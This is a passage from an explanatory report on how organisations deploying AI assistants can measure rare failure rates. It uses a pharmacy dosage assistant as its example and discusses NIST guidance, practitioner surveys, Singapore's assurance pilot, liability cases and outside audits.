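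The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years, a harm that a doctor checking one renewal would not see. It also objected that the state had not consulted it. The state declined and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, pointed to the oversight by licensed physicians.

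Reviewing decisions before they take effect is the best answer to the objection, because a person can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Reviewing a sample afterwards protects patients much less. If staff read 10% of decisions and find one serious error, they should expect about nine more among the decisions they didn't read. Where a rare error could be fatal, 250 reviews aren't enough to justify removing the doctor, because even if they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 1.2%.

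At the pharmacy, a pharmacist could check every dosage reply before it is sent during the 1% stage. Checking about 1,000 such conversations would take 50 hours, and the pharmacist's corrections would become labelled cases for the judge. Customers would have to wait for their answers, and the pharmacist could become less alert to rare errors, as graders do. The managers could test the pharmacist's alertness by adding a few replies with deliberate errors, while making sure that none reaches a customer.

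A small release and a quick rollback reduce the number of people harmed, but the pharmacy must still tell users that the assistant is new and how to reach a pharmacist. Defenders of staged release can reasonably reply that the existing service makes mistakes too. If the telephone line gives wrong advice in 1 call in 2,000, keeping customers on it also puts some of them at risk. The pharmacy can only make this argument if it has graded a sample of its own calls with the rubric it uses for the assistant.

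## What NIST asks deployers to do

NIST, the US standards agency, has published a series of documents on managing and measuring the risks of AI. Together they cover most of the methods described so far. A deployer like the pharmacy can learn from them which questions to ask, who should take part and what to write down, but much less about how many tests to run.

### The Framework and its revision

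NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. It divides the work into four functions, which the pharmacy could apply like this:

- Govern: the managers set the tolerance of 1 wrong dose in 10,000 conversations and decide who can block a release.
- Map: staff describe who will use the assistant and list what could go wrong, such as a parent combining two products with the same painkiller.
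- Measure: staff test for those failures and estimate how often they happen.
- Manage: staff repair faults, withdraw bad versions and telephone affected customers.

Governing applies to the whole organisation at every stage, while the other three functions can apply to one system at a particular stage. The pharmacy could therefore decide once who can block a release, but it would map and measure each AI system separately.

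NIST published the Framework in January 2023 and was still rewriting it in August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has also started a companion for critical infrastructure, whose concept note is dated 7 April 2026 on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A deployer that cites the Framework should record which version it used, though none of the three topics affects how a pharmacy counts wrong doses.

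### The Generative AI Profile

The most useful companion for a deployer is AI 600-1, usually called the Generative AI Profile. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), as it is formally titled, describes 12 risks of systems that generate text, images and other content. The pharmacy's main concern is "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a system presents confidently. The profile then lists suggested actions in long tables, each with a number that starts with GV, MP, MS or MG, for govern, map, measure and manage.

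NIST warns that not every action applies to every organisation, and that some matter to developers but not to deployers. Each table ends with a list of the kinds of work it concerns, which gives deployers a rough guide to the actions that apply to them. Regular adversarial testing, for example, appears as MP-2.3-005 in a table for developers, domain experts and testers, and in nearly the same form as MS-4.2-001 in a table that includes deployment. If the pharmacy read only the first table, it might leave the testing to its model's developer.

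#### Regular adversarial testing (MP-2.3-005)

Under this action, an organisation plans regular tests in which people try to manipulate or misuse the system. NIST doesn't define "regular". The pharmacy could hold a red-team exercise before launch, after every model change, and twice a year in between.

A team that read only this action might spend the whole exercise on hostile customers, so the pharmacy should combine it with MP-5.1-005, which covers role-playing and red-teaming to find unforeseen failures. Having a tester play a tired parent, for example, fits better under MP-5.1-005.

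#### Monitoring a rented model (GV-6.2-004)

Because the pharmacy rents its model, NIST also asks it to have policies for continuously monitoring other organisations' AI systems while they are in use. NIST doesn't specify what to monitor. A company could claim to comply by checking every minute whether the model responds, or by reading a random sample of conversations every week, but only reading the conversations would reveal an increase in wrong doses.

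Neighbouring actions are more concrete. GV-6.2-006 covers testing the fallback, which may be manual, so the pharmacy should practise switching the assistant off and sending customers to the telephone line. Under GV-6.2-007, it would check its contract's terms on liability when the model changes over time, and ask the developer to report serious incidents. Those reports would help with faults like Anthropic's misrouted requests, which a deployer's own tests can easily miss. MG-3.1-003 calls for reassessing a model's risks after connecting it to retrieved documents, which applies to the pharmacy because its assistant retrieves leaflets.

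#### Sharing test results (MS-2.3-003)

NIST suggests sharing pre-launch test results with the people concerned, such as those who can approve the release. The pharmacy's testers would satisfy this by giving their results to the managers, and customers might never see them. Under MG-4.2-001, the pharmacy would also monitor the assistant regularly and publish reports on its performance, the feedback received and the improvements made. The action doesn't specify which figures the reports should include. A report that 98% of customers were satisfied would fit its wording, even if it left out the number of wrong doses and the sample size.

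#### Claims about validity (MS-2.5-001)

NIST warns against extrapolating a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". In an appendix, it gives examples of weak evidence, including a model's results on professional licensing exams. If a developer announces that its model passed a pharmacist's exam, a pharmacy using the model still doesn't know whether its assistant will ask for a child's age. The pharmacy's managers can't learn this from seeing a few good answers in a meeting either.

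The warning is sound, but the pharmacy has to decide for itself when an assessment stops being narrow. A random sample of 300 real conversations without a wrong dose is systematic, but it supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, which isn't enough to show that the rate is within the managers' tolerance. This action serves a broader outcome that includes documenting the limits of a result, so the pharmacy should publish the 1% figure along with the kind of conversations it sampled.

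#### Other actions a deployer can use

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the pharmacy could do |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds and use them when approving a launch | Write down the tolerance and the launch rule before testing |
| GV-1.5-003 | Keep a history of testing methods | Save old versions of the rubric, the judge's prompt and the test cases |
| MS-1.3-003 | Check that the people running feedback exercises did not help develop the same model | Choose a red-team leader who had no part in building the assistant |
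| MS-2.13-001 | Estimate the bias and variance of the measurements | Report the LLM judge's catch rate and false-flag rate |
| MS-1.1-009 | Record which risks cannot be measured in numbers, and why | Explain that staff had time to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000 |
| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for switching the system off | Withdraw a new version after four confirmed wrong doses at the 1% stage |

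MS-1.1-009, which covers documenting risks that can't be measured, may be the most valuable of NIST's suggested actions here, because a small deployer often can't measure its rarest failures. For a pharmacy, a written record of this limit would give managers a reason to keep a pharmacist checking the model's replies. Without that record, they could mistake a lack of evidence for a good result.

### Field tests and red teams

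In the Profile's appendix, NIST acknowledges that current methods of pre-launch testing may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for real use. It suggests field tests as one remedy. Participants use the application in conditions similar to its real setting, while staff observe what they ask, how they understand the replies and what they do next. NIST says that field tests with large groups of users can provide estimates of how likely a harm is in real use.

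NIST doesn't say how large the groups should be. The pharmacy would need the 3,000 or so clean dosage conversations calculated earlier. NIST recommends informed consent and payment for participants. Paying 3,000 people £10 each for one conversation would cost £30,000, plus the pharmacist's time to read the conversations. The participants would know they were in a test, and someone with no sick child at home may type a neater question than a worried parent, so the real failure rate could be higher than the measured one.

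NIST comes closest to describing how to measure a failure rate in MS-2.11-002, an action about bias. It suggests sampling a fraction of live traffic and labelling it by hand to find out how common denigrating content is. The pharmacy could do the same for wrong doses, using random samples like those described earlier. NIST doesn't give a sample size for this either.

NIST links the quality of red-teaming results to the team's background and expertise, and recommends teams that know the field and the social and cultural setting of the application. It describes several kinds of team. Members of the public bring their own experience and tend to be more effective in large groups. Specialists bring knowledge of the field and, if they are scarce, can check or improve the public's prompts. An AI system can also generate attacks alongside people, at a lower cost.

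The pharmacy could ask 50 customers to write messages as they would at home, typing errors included, and have two pharmacists improve the messages and judge the replies. This would use the pharmacists' time for work only they can do. NIST also recommends analyzing red-team results further before using them to make decisions. For the pharmacy, that should include checking that nobody has reported the share of successful attacks as a failure rate.

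### What the ARIA pilot adds

NIST has tried several of these ideas itself. Its ARIA pilot, described earlier, put applications through scripted prompts, red-teaming and field tests, and NIST (2025) reported the results in AI 700-2. After each field test, participants filled in a questionnaire. Those who had planned a meal rated how strongly they agreed that the application had given them information that conflicted with their diet, and how likely they were to cook the meal. The pharmacy could ask pilot customers how likely they would be to follow the advice they received. A wrong dose is more dangerous if it sounds right to customers, and a pharmacist can't tell whether it does by reading only the conversation.

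The red-team questionnaire had a similar question about how often it was obvious that an attack had succeeded. If the pharmacy's testers answered "rarely", its managers would know that customers were unlikely to spot the errors either, so complaints would be a poor warning.

Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues in the pilot, and even simple applications could be hard to judge. The annotators were asked 741 times whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide the other 111 times (15%). A smaller set of judgements, which NIST labels "calibrated", had 49 yes answers and 218 no answers. Neither set gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because the dialogues came from a mix of scripts, attackers and ordinary users. NIST lists measuring the uncertainty in its scores as future work, so deployers can copy the pilot's design, but it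 doesn't give them a way to put a limit on how often a rare failure occurs.

### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually scored automatically, for comparing AI systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists deployers among the intended readers. The draft covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October 2026.

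The pharmacy's regression suite resembles a small private benchmark, so much of this advice should carry over. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by researchers at Princeton University, the draft tells evaluators to state what they want to learn, look for bugs in the tests, and qualify their claims appropriately. It also recognises that a high-stakes assessment may focus on the worst behaviour instead of the average. For the pharmacy, that means reporting the cold-remedy case separately.

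NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but suggests they may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Most deployers fit that description, though they still can't get a failure rate from a benchmark.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 covers how far a benchmark result applies beyond the benchmark's own questions. *New Report*, the agency's February 2026 summary, distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system performs on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would perform on the wider population of similar questions. The same score can estimate benchmark accuracy precisely but generalised accuracy only roughly.

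Suppose the pharmacy runs 200 questions ten times each and 90% of the replies pass. Two quite different assistants could produce this result:

| | 20 questions always fail and 180 always pass | Every question passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Exactly 90% | 90%, give or take 1.3 points |
| Generalised accuracy | 90%, give or take 4.2 points | 90%, give or take 1.3 points |

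For n questions with k runs each, the variance of the estimate of generalised accuracy is

variance between questions / n + average variance within a question / (n × k)

Only the second part matters for benchmark accuracy. Extra runs shrink it but don't affect the first part. If some questions always fail, the pharmacy needs more questions, and repeating the old ones wastes money. If failures are random, extra runs help with both measures.

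In NIST's tests, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two public tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one with logic questions. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less from run to run on each question but more between questions. The averages alone would not have shown these differences.

NIST also describes a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. When NIST applied it to 22 models on three public benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. On one science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This may mean that different questions are hard for people and for models, or that the ratings were wrong.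 Either way, the pharmacists shouldn't trust their guesses about which questions will be hard for the assistant.

None of this solves the problem of rare failures. If every reply passes, the usual version of such a model can't produce a finite estimate, because a 100% pass rate corresponds to infinite ability on its scale. The "wider population" also means only questions like those in the test, so a set of single-product questions still wouldn't show how the system handles customers who ask about two products.

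### Designing an assessment

Deployers that want to combine several kinds of test can look at another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026). "TEVV" is short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment around an organisation's own goals. The assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, the pieces that relate to what the organisation wants to measure.

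The pharmacy's Events might be a regression run, a red-team exercise and a pilot with real customers. Its Tools might include the LLM judge and a questionnaire, and its Blocks might cover wrong doses, missing warnings and unnecessary refusals. Starting from its goals could keep the pharmacy from collecting satisfaction scores just because its software records them. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026, so the draft will probably change.

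### Comments on the benchmark draft

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers argue that running each question several times to measure reliability should be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also ask for reports on the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database.

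The Princeton researchers distinguish systems that help a person from systems that act alone. An agent with 90% accuracy might be acceptable for helping a person but not for acting alone. The pharmacy's assistant would move from the first role to the second during its launch. While a pharmacist approves every dosage reply, a wrong draft wastes some time, but the same draft could harm a child once the pharmacist stops checking. The managers should therefore treat the end of those checks as a separate launch decision and require stronger evidence for it than for the initial launch.

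Eighteen civil-society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), proposed tougher standards for areas such as housing, lending and healthcare. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls for human oversight, monitoring after launch and separate results for legally protected groups. It also asks NIST to recommend what to do if an evaluation shows that a system is unfit for its purpose.

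The letter draws on NFHA's own test of how language models recommend houses, in which manual checks found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that the evaluation would break if a developer withdrew the model used as the judge. The pharmacy should therefore keep enough labelled conversations to check a replacement. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises a different issue, which is that people without technical training use evaluation results for certification and insurance.

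Outsiders can't tell whether these views are typical. NIST told commenters that CAISI did not plan to publish the feedback, and the agency does not appear to have replied to it publicly. The easiest comments to find are those their writers posted, and a company that wanted weaker guidance may have preferred to email its comments without posting them.

### The missing numbers

The Profile's suggested actions and appendix don't specify a number of tests, a numerical tolerance, or a method for bounding a rare failure rate. The announcements of AI 800-2 and AI 200-2 don't mention any of these either. AI 800-3 provides a method for estimating accuracy, which is useful for common failures. NIST's ARIA pilot included 508 dialogues, but that number is not a recommended sample size for deployers.

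The gap is clearest in the Profile's Measure 2.6, under which an organisation should demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk doesn't exceed its tolerance. For the pharmacy, this would mean showing that wrong doses occur in fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000. NIST lists seven actions under this measure, which cover topics such as harmful training data, generated code and attempts to get round safeguards, but none involves estimating how often the application fails.

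NIST has reasons for avoiding numbers. Its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a proposed international standard on AI testing, explains that methods are changing too quickly for detailed technical rules. It acknowledges that complex systems need more tests to support valid conclusions, but that organisations can run only so many. It also warns that some characteristics of systems based on language models probably cannot be established with certainty, and that people who receive the results need to understand that many findings are only probabilities.

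NIST is right not to set a universal tolerance, but it could publish the formula that connects a tolerance to a number of tests. The formula is the same for every application and has been in medical journals for decades. One risk is that deployers might treat 3,000 tests without a failure as a guarantee and fill them with easy questions. NIST could reduce that risk by stating, next to the formula, when it holds.

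Singapore's guidance is more specific. IMDA's starter kit focuses on applications built on language models and suggests how many prompts to use, which gives a small team a starting point that NIST's Profile doesn't. Even its largest suggestion, 200 prompts, would leave the pharmacy with an upper bound about 150 times its tolerance. Like NIST, IMDA lets each organisation set its own threshold for launch. NAAIMES (2026), another guide on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, doesn't fill the gap because it excludes red-teaming, interpreting results and building your own evaluations. It refers readers who test agents to other documents, including NIST's AI 800-2.

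## Staff, skills and incentives

A deployer can use the methods described so far only if somebody has the time and skill and the managers are willing to hear a bad result. Researchers have recently asked people who build applications how they test. Their studies show who does the testing and what gets in the way, but none measured how often the participants' applications fail.

### Who does the testing

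In many young companies, testing is nobody's main job. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI companies from a start-up accelerator's network. At 19 of them (70.4%), developers test the product as a side task. Five have dedicated testers, and three depend entirely on users' feedback after launch. Asked whether each update improved the product, 17 companies reported low confidence, two reported none and seven reported high confidence. Those seven had established evaluation systems, though the survey didn't check whether their confidence was justified.

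Suppose the pharmacy's developer tested the application on the side, reading conversations for two hours a week. At three minutes each, that comes to about 2,080 conversations a year. If these were a random sample and none contained a wrong dose, they would support an upper bound of about 1 in 700 on the rate of wrong doses, 14 times the tolerance. A software developer would also miss wrong doses that a pharmacist would catch.

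Large companies have more people but still do much of the work by hand. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people on product teams at Microsoft and then ran a survey, in which 76.6% of respondents reported laborious manual testing. (Van der Maden and colleagues later cited this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, which is a different claim.)

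People also do most of the checking of agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, collected 306 survey responses and focused on the 86 that described agents in use or in a pilot. Of the 31 that answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on human checks, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on rules, and many combined these methods. Because so few answered, the 95% interval around the 74% is wide, from about 57% to 86%.

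The human check is often an expert who approves the agent's suggestions before anyone acts on them. This prevents harm, but the deployer can calculate a failure rate only if the expert records each correction. If a pharmacist corrects a draft dose without recording the change, the customer is protected but the deployer doesn't learn that the agent made a mistake.

Prepared test sets are less common. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 15 had no set of tasks with expected results. Those 15 relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, four built their sets from existing material, such as logs and support tickets, and one started from scratch with expert labels. Some teams had good reasons not to have a test set. Two worked in fields with little public data and needed months to collect and label examples, and another served clients whose tools differed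 so much that a shared test set was impractical.

New developers may arrive with similar habits. In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 reports by third-year university students who had worked in 21 teams to build applications on language models. The students most often explored the application by hand with some goal in mind. Unplanned manual testing was the next most common approach, and fewer teams wrote scripted cases or automated tests. The course taught software testing and counted it towards the grade, but the students had no formal instruction in testing prompts.

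| Study | Who took part | When | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 26 interviewees and 182 survey respondents who worked with language models, all at Microsoft | Published 2024 | One company; fewer than 3% of the 12,878 people emailed replied |
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviewees, from firms with under 5 staff to firms with over 500 | February to May 2025 | Recruited through professional networks; self-reported |
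| Pan and colleagues | 20 teams interviewed; 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in use or in a pilot | April to November 2025 | Recruited partly through the researchers' networks; respondents could skip questions |
| Lu and colleagues | 27 of 50 invited companies from one accelerator's network | December 2025 to January 2026 | Small sample; the survey accompanied a benchmark meant to fill the gap it found |
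| Magalhaes and colleagues | 99 students in 21 teams | Published 2025 | Students in one course; ChatGPT picked out the passages, which two researchers then checked |

None of these groups is a random sample of deployers, so the percentages can't be generalised to the whole industry. People who agree to discuss testing probably care about it more than most, and van der Maden and colleagues warn that they may have missed teams that had given up on formal evaluation. Practice elsewhere could therefore be worse. Although the studies cover very different organisations, they agree that people do much of the checking and that systematic test sets are uncommon.

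### The skills that teams lack

Software engineers usually expect every test to pass. An interviewee in Nahar and colleagues' study described a benchmark on which the application failed 63 cases. Someone with research training would see the failures as evidence of the system's limits, but engineers tended to treat them as bugs to fix before continuing. At the pharmacy, an engineer with this habit might delete a difficult case to restore a perfect score.

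About a third of the Microsoft respondents (33.5%) had involved data scientists in writing tests, and nearly all of them found it helpful. An engineer on a team without a data scientist said that nobody could explain what the system was doing or how to repair it. The pharmacy likewise needs both a pharmacist who can recognise a wrong dose and someone who knows enough about sampling to say what 300 tests without an error prove.

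Teams that have the tools don't always use them well. Among the Microsoft respondents, 50.6% had tried LLM judges, and 65.6% reported that evaluations with language models were unreliable. Some teams used a judge to check the syntax of generated code, which an ordinary program could have done better. One participant described three layers of protection against harmful answers: the model's training, its instructions, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues counted only the filter as a real safeguard, so a manager who heard about three layers would have had too much confidence in the product.

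Skilled staff may also lack access to the evidence they need. Microsoft's privacy rules prevent developers from reading commercial customers' conversations, so one participant had to improve a feature without seeing what it had written for those customers. The pharmacy's pharmacists would be better placed than those developers if the contracts and privacy notices allowed them to read customers' questions.

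### Getting anyone to act on the results

Of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements. Part of the difficulty is technical, because a team can't tell from a low score which component caused it. But teams may also have no obligation to act on a low score. One participant described a team that could not say what it would do if its groundedness score, a measure similar to faithfulness, came out at 0.5. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

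Ten participants had to lobby colleagues for time and money to evaluate their products. One said that early in a project, user studies mattered only as far as they helped win more funding. Another described what happened when testers reported problems late in development: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." He added that nobody would ever invest in fixing the known faults afterwards.

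These individual accounts don't establish how often managers ignore results, but they show that better training alone would not be enough. Unless the pharmacy's managers give someone the authority to stop a launch, a skilled tester may only describe a problem more accurately without changing the company's decision to tolerate it.

### What NIST heard about monitoring

The most detailed official account of these obstacles is AI 800-4, the March 2026 report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues at NIST. They drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, which the pharmacy could use as a checklist:

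| Kind of monitoring | A question for the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the doses still right after the developer updates its model? |
| Operational | Does the assistant respond promptly, and do the logs record every conversation? |
| Human factors | Do parents understand the replies, and do they trust them too much? |
| Security | Can someone obtain another customer's prescriptions? |
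| Compliance | Does the assistant follow privacy law and the rules on selling medicines? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do customers stop consulting pharmacists, and does their health suffer? |

Workshop participants mentioned the cost of thorough monitoring, especially for long agent tasks and for checks that need people. They had trouble hiring qualified experts and training existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Another complained that approval for even low-risk studies with people could take months. At the pharmacy, a delay like that could mean staff telephone customers about a version of the assistant that has already been replaced.

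Participants also described commercial pressure, including a "move fast and break things" attitude even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and few incentives to report incidents. Suppliers can charge for monitoring only if customers want it. Some companies may prefer to keep socially useful information private because releasing it would embarrass them. Concerns about legal exposure and trade secrets also appear in the literature.

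Rao and colleagues took these remarks from workshop notes, kept the speakers anonymous and did not count how many people shared each view. The report is therefore good evidence that the obstacles exist, but it can't show which matters most or how many deployers face them.

### Whether a deployer can buy the expertise

A deployer that lacks testers can hire outside ones, an approach Singapore tried in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025 by IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for internal users and five for external ones, and most had a person checking the output. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and its tester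 had to come from outside the organisation that had built or deployed it.

Deciding what to test took the specialists considerable work. They mostly built test sets for the particular application, and many added red-teaming or simulations. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check external applications for harmful content. The main lesson about data was that nobody already had the right test set, so people and AI systems had to create one. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), the organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results.

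Outside specialists could therefore build the pharmacy's test runner, lead a red-team exercise and measure the LLM judge's errors, which could save the staff from learning statistics. The pharmacy would still have to decide what counts as a wrong dose and how many to tolerate, which is a decision about how much risk its customers should bear. It would also have to supply pharmacists or pay for outside ones.

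Measuring rare failures takes many hours even with an outside tester. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that the pilot took "hundreds of hours" in total, an average of at most about 60 hours for each of the 17 applications. If the testers had spent all of that time reading conversations at the pharmacy's pace, they could have read about 1,200 per application, enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in 400. The summary of the pilot gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how reliable any of the applications were.

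The organisers wanted to create a market for AI testing as well as learn from one, so they had reason to present the pilot as a success. But their published lessons are mostly about difficulties, and the participants asked for industry standards and an accreditation scheme for testers. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the pilot's successor, an ongoing programme launched on 7 July 2025 that connects deployers with testers.

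Without accreditation for testers, a deployer that knows little about testing has trouble recognising a good one. The pharmacy could give two firms an old version of its assistant with a dosage fault that its pharmacists already understand, without mentioning the fault. It would learn more from which firm found the fault, and how clearly each explained what its tests had missed, than from the firms' brochures.

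### Why managers might prefer not to know

Suppose the pharmacy can afford the staff and has found good testers. The managers might still choose not to measure the rate of wrong doses, because:

1. Testing costs money now.
2. Failures cost money later, and part of the cost falls on other people.
3. Opponents can use a measured failure rate against the pharmacy.
4. Outsiders can't check what the pharmacy says about its failure rate, so it gains little by being honest.

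A company that cared only about money would test enough to find common faults and stop before measuring rare ones. Two surveys are consistent with this but don't prove it. In Lu and colleagues' survey of 27 companies, 16 named unstable output as a main technical challenge and only four named safety or compliance risks. Pan and colleagues found that 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

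Managers have motives other than profit, and pharmacists have professional duties that don't depend on it. Several outside pressures also counter the profit motive, but how well they work depends on whether anyone notices a failure.

#### Testing costs money now

If a pharmacist's time costs £40 an hour, the 1,500 hours needed to read 30,000 conversations cost £60,000. At a true rate of 1 in 20,000, the pharmacist would find one or two wrong doses, at about £40,000 each. A manager could easily decide that the money is better spent elsewhere.

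Early testing is much better value for money, because it reveals common faults that would cost more to fix after launch. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, one team reported saving weeks by reusing its evaluation tools and records across projects. A deployer therefore has a commercial reason to maintain a regression suite. It has much less reason to read the last 27,000 conversations, which mostly show how safe the assistant already is.

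#### Other people bear part of the harm

Suppose that measuring and repairing the assistant costs £60,000 and prevents 200 wrong doses a month. Most wrong doses do no damage, but a few put someone in hospital, and the average harm is £100. Over a year the work prevents 2,400 wrong doses and £240,000 of harm, four times what it costs. But testing pays for the pharmacy itself only if

share of the harm that the pharmacy pays for × harm prevented > cost of testing

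If the pharmacy pays for 10% of the harm through refunds and compensation, the project saves it £24,000 but leaves it with a net loss of £36,000. The pharmacy breaks even if it pays for 25%.

Legal liability raises that share. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

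The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. If a similar fault misled 1,000 customers and ten of them won the same amount, the total would be about C$8,120, or roughly C$8 per misled customer, which is unlikely to justify spending much on testing. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. The case matters mostly because it shows that "the chatbot said it" is a weak excuse.

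Personal injury claims can be much larger. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. This early ruling did not decide whether the company was at fault, and the parties later agreed to settle. Character Technologies developed its own model, so the case doesn't show how a court would divide blame between a developer and a pharmacy.

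Customers can sue only over failures they notice and can prove. Moffatt knew exactly what he had lost and had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A parent whose child becomes ill after too much medicine may blame the original illness. Liability therefore puts more pressure on deployers whose failures are easy to notice and prove.

Reputation has the same limit, because it depends on customers noticing errors. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a programming tool, told customers that each subscription was restricted to one device, a policy that did not exist. Customers noticed quickly because the invented rule affected them directly. They compared notes online, some announced that they were cancelling, and a founder apologised publicly. Parents who each received a plausible but wrong dose from an application would have no reason to compare notes.

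#### A failure rate is a risky document

The fear of legal exposure that Rao and colleagues report is rational. Suppose the pharmacy's managers write down a tolerance of 1 wrong dose in 10,000 conversations, and a child is later harmed. The family's lawyer could tell the court that the managers had decided in advance to accept 1,200 wrong doses a year. If the pharmacy had never calculated a rate, the lawyer could not say this.

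Having no records is also risky. The tribunal in *Moffatt* found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and a company that had never tested its chatbot would find it hard to show that it had. The pharmacy could strengthen its defence with test records, repairs, a stated reason for the tolerance and a measured error rate for its telephone line.

A test record is most damaging to a deployer when it shows that staff found a serious fault and managers did nothing. This gives managers who are not prepared to act on the results a bad reason to avoid testing. A launch rule written before testing reduces that temptation, because it commits them to fix or withdraw the application if the tests find a serious fault.

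Companies can also test in private and publish selectively. If the assistant's failure rate is exactly at the tolerance, a run of 30,000 tests has only a 5% chance of coming out clean. But if the staff do five such runs, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be clean, and they can publish that one. Readers could trust the figure much more if the pharmacy had registered each run with an outsider before starting it.

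#### Outsiders can't check the claim

When customers can't tell an assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations from one that fails once in 1,000, a pharmacy with the safer assistant can't use that safety to charge more or attract more customers. Business customers, insurers and auditors can sometimes get evidence that the public can't.

**Contracts.** If the pharmacy licensed its assistant to a chain of shops, the chain could demand test results, prompt notice of serious failures and compensation. The chain would do better to require a pharmacist to read 3,000 random dosage conversations every quarter and report the result within two weeks, because a promise that the assistant will fail "less than once in 10,000 conversations" would be hard to enforce. Deployers do negotiate specific terms, though members of the public can't. One healthcare team interviewed by Pan and colleagues had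 a contract that barred the model's developer from training on the team's medical records. Contracts can also block evidence, since promises of privacy to business customers may prevent a supplier from sharing its logs.

An insurer could offer a lower premium to deployers with good test records. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This gives deployers a reason to test, because the tool's initial performance has to be measured. But the cover wouldn't apply to an assistant that has always given wrong doses at the same rate, because its performance hasn't got worse. Other insurers prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A deployer whose policy has such an exclusion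 must pay for its own failures, which gives it more reason to test, but an injured customer may get nothing if a small deployer goes bankrupt.

Insurers may also struggle to set a fair price. They normally learn how often accidents happen by comparing many customers' claims, but many deployers rent the same few models. A fault in one model could produce claims from hundreds of deployers in the same week.

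**Outside audits.** An auditor can check a claim without repeating all the work behind it. The auditor could draw the sample from the pharmacy's logs, so that staff can't leave out difficult conversations, and secretly add 20 conversations with wrong doses. If the pharmacists catch all 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss no more than 14% of such errors. A clean sample of 30,000 would then support an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 8,600 instead of 1 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence in the combined result. Preparing and reading the 20 conversations would take a few hours. If the added errors were easy to spot, though, the test would overstate the pharmacists' accuracy.

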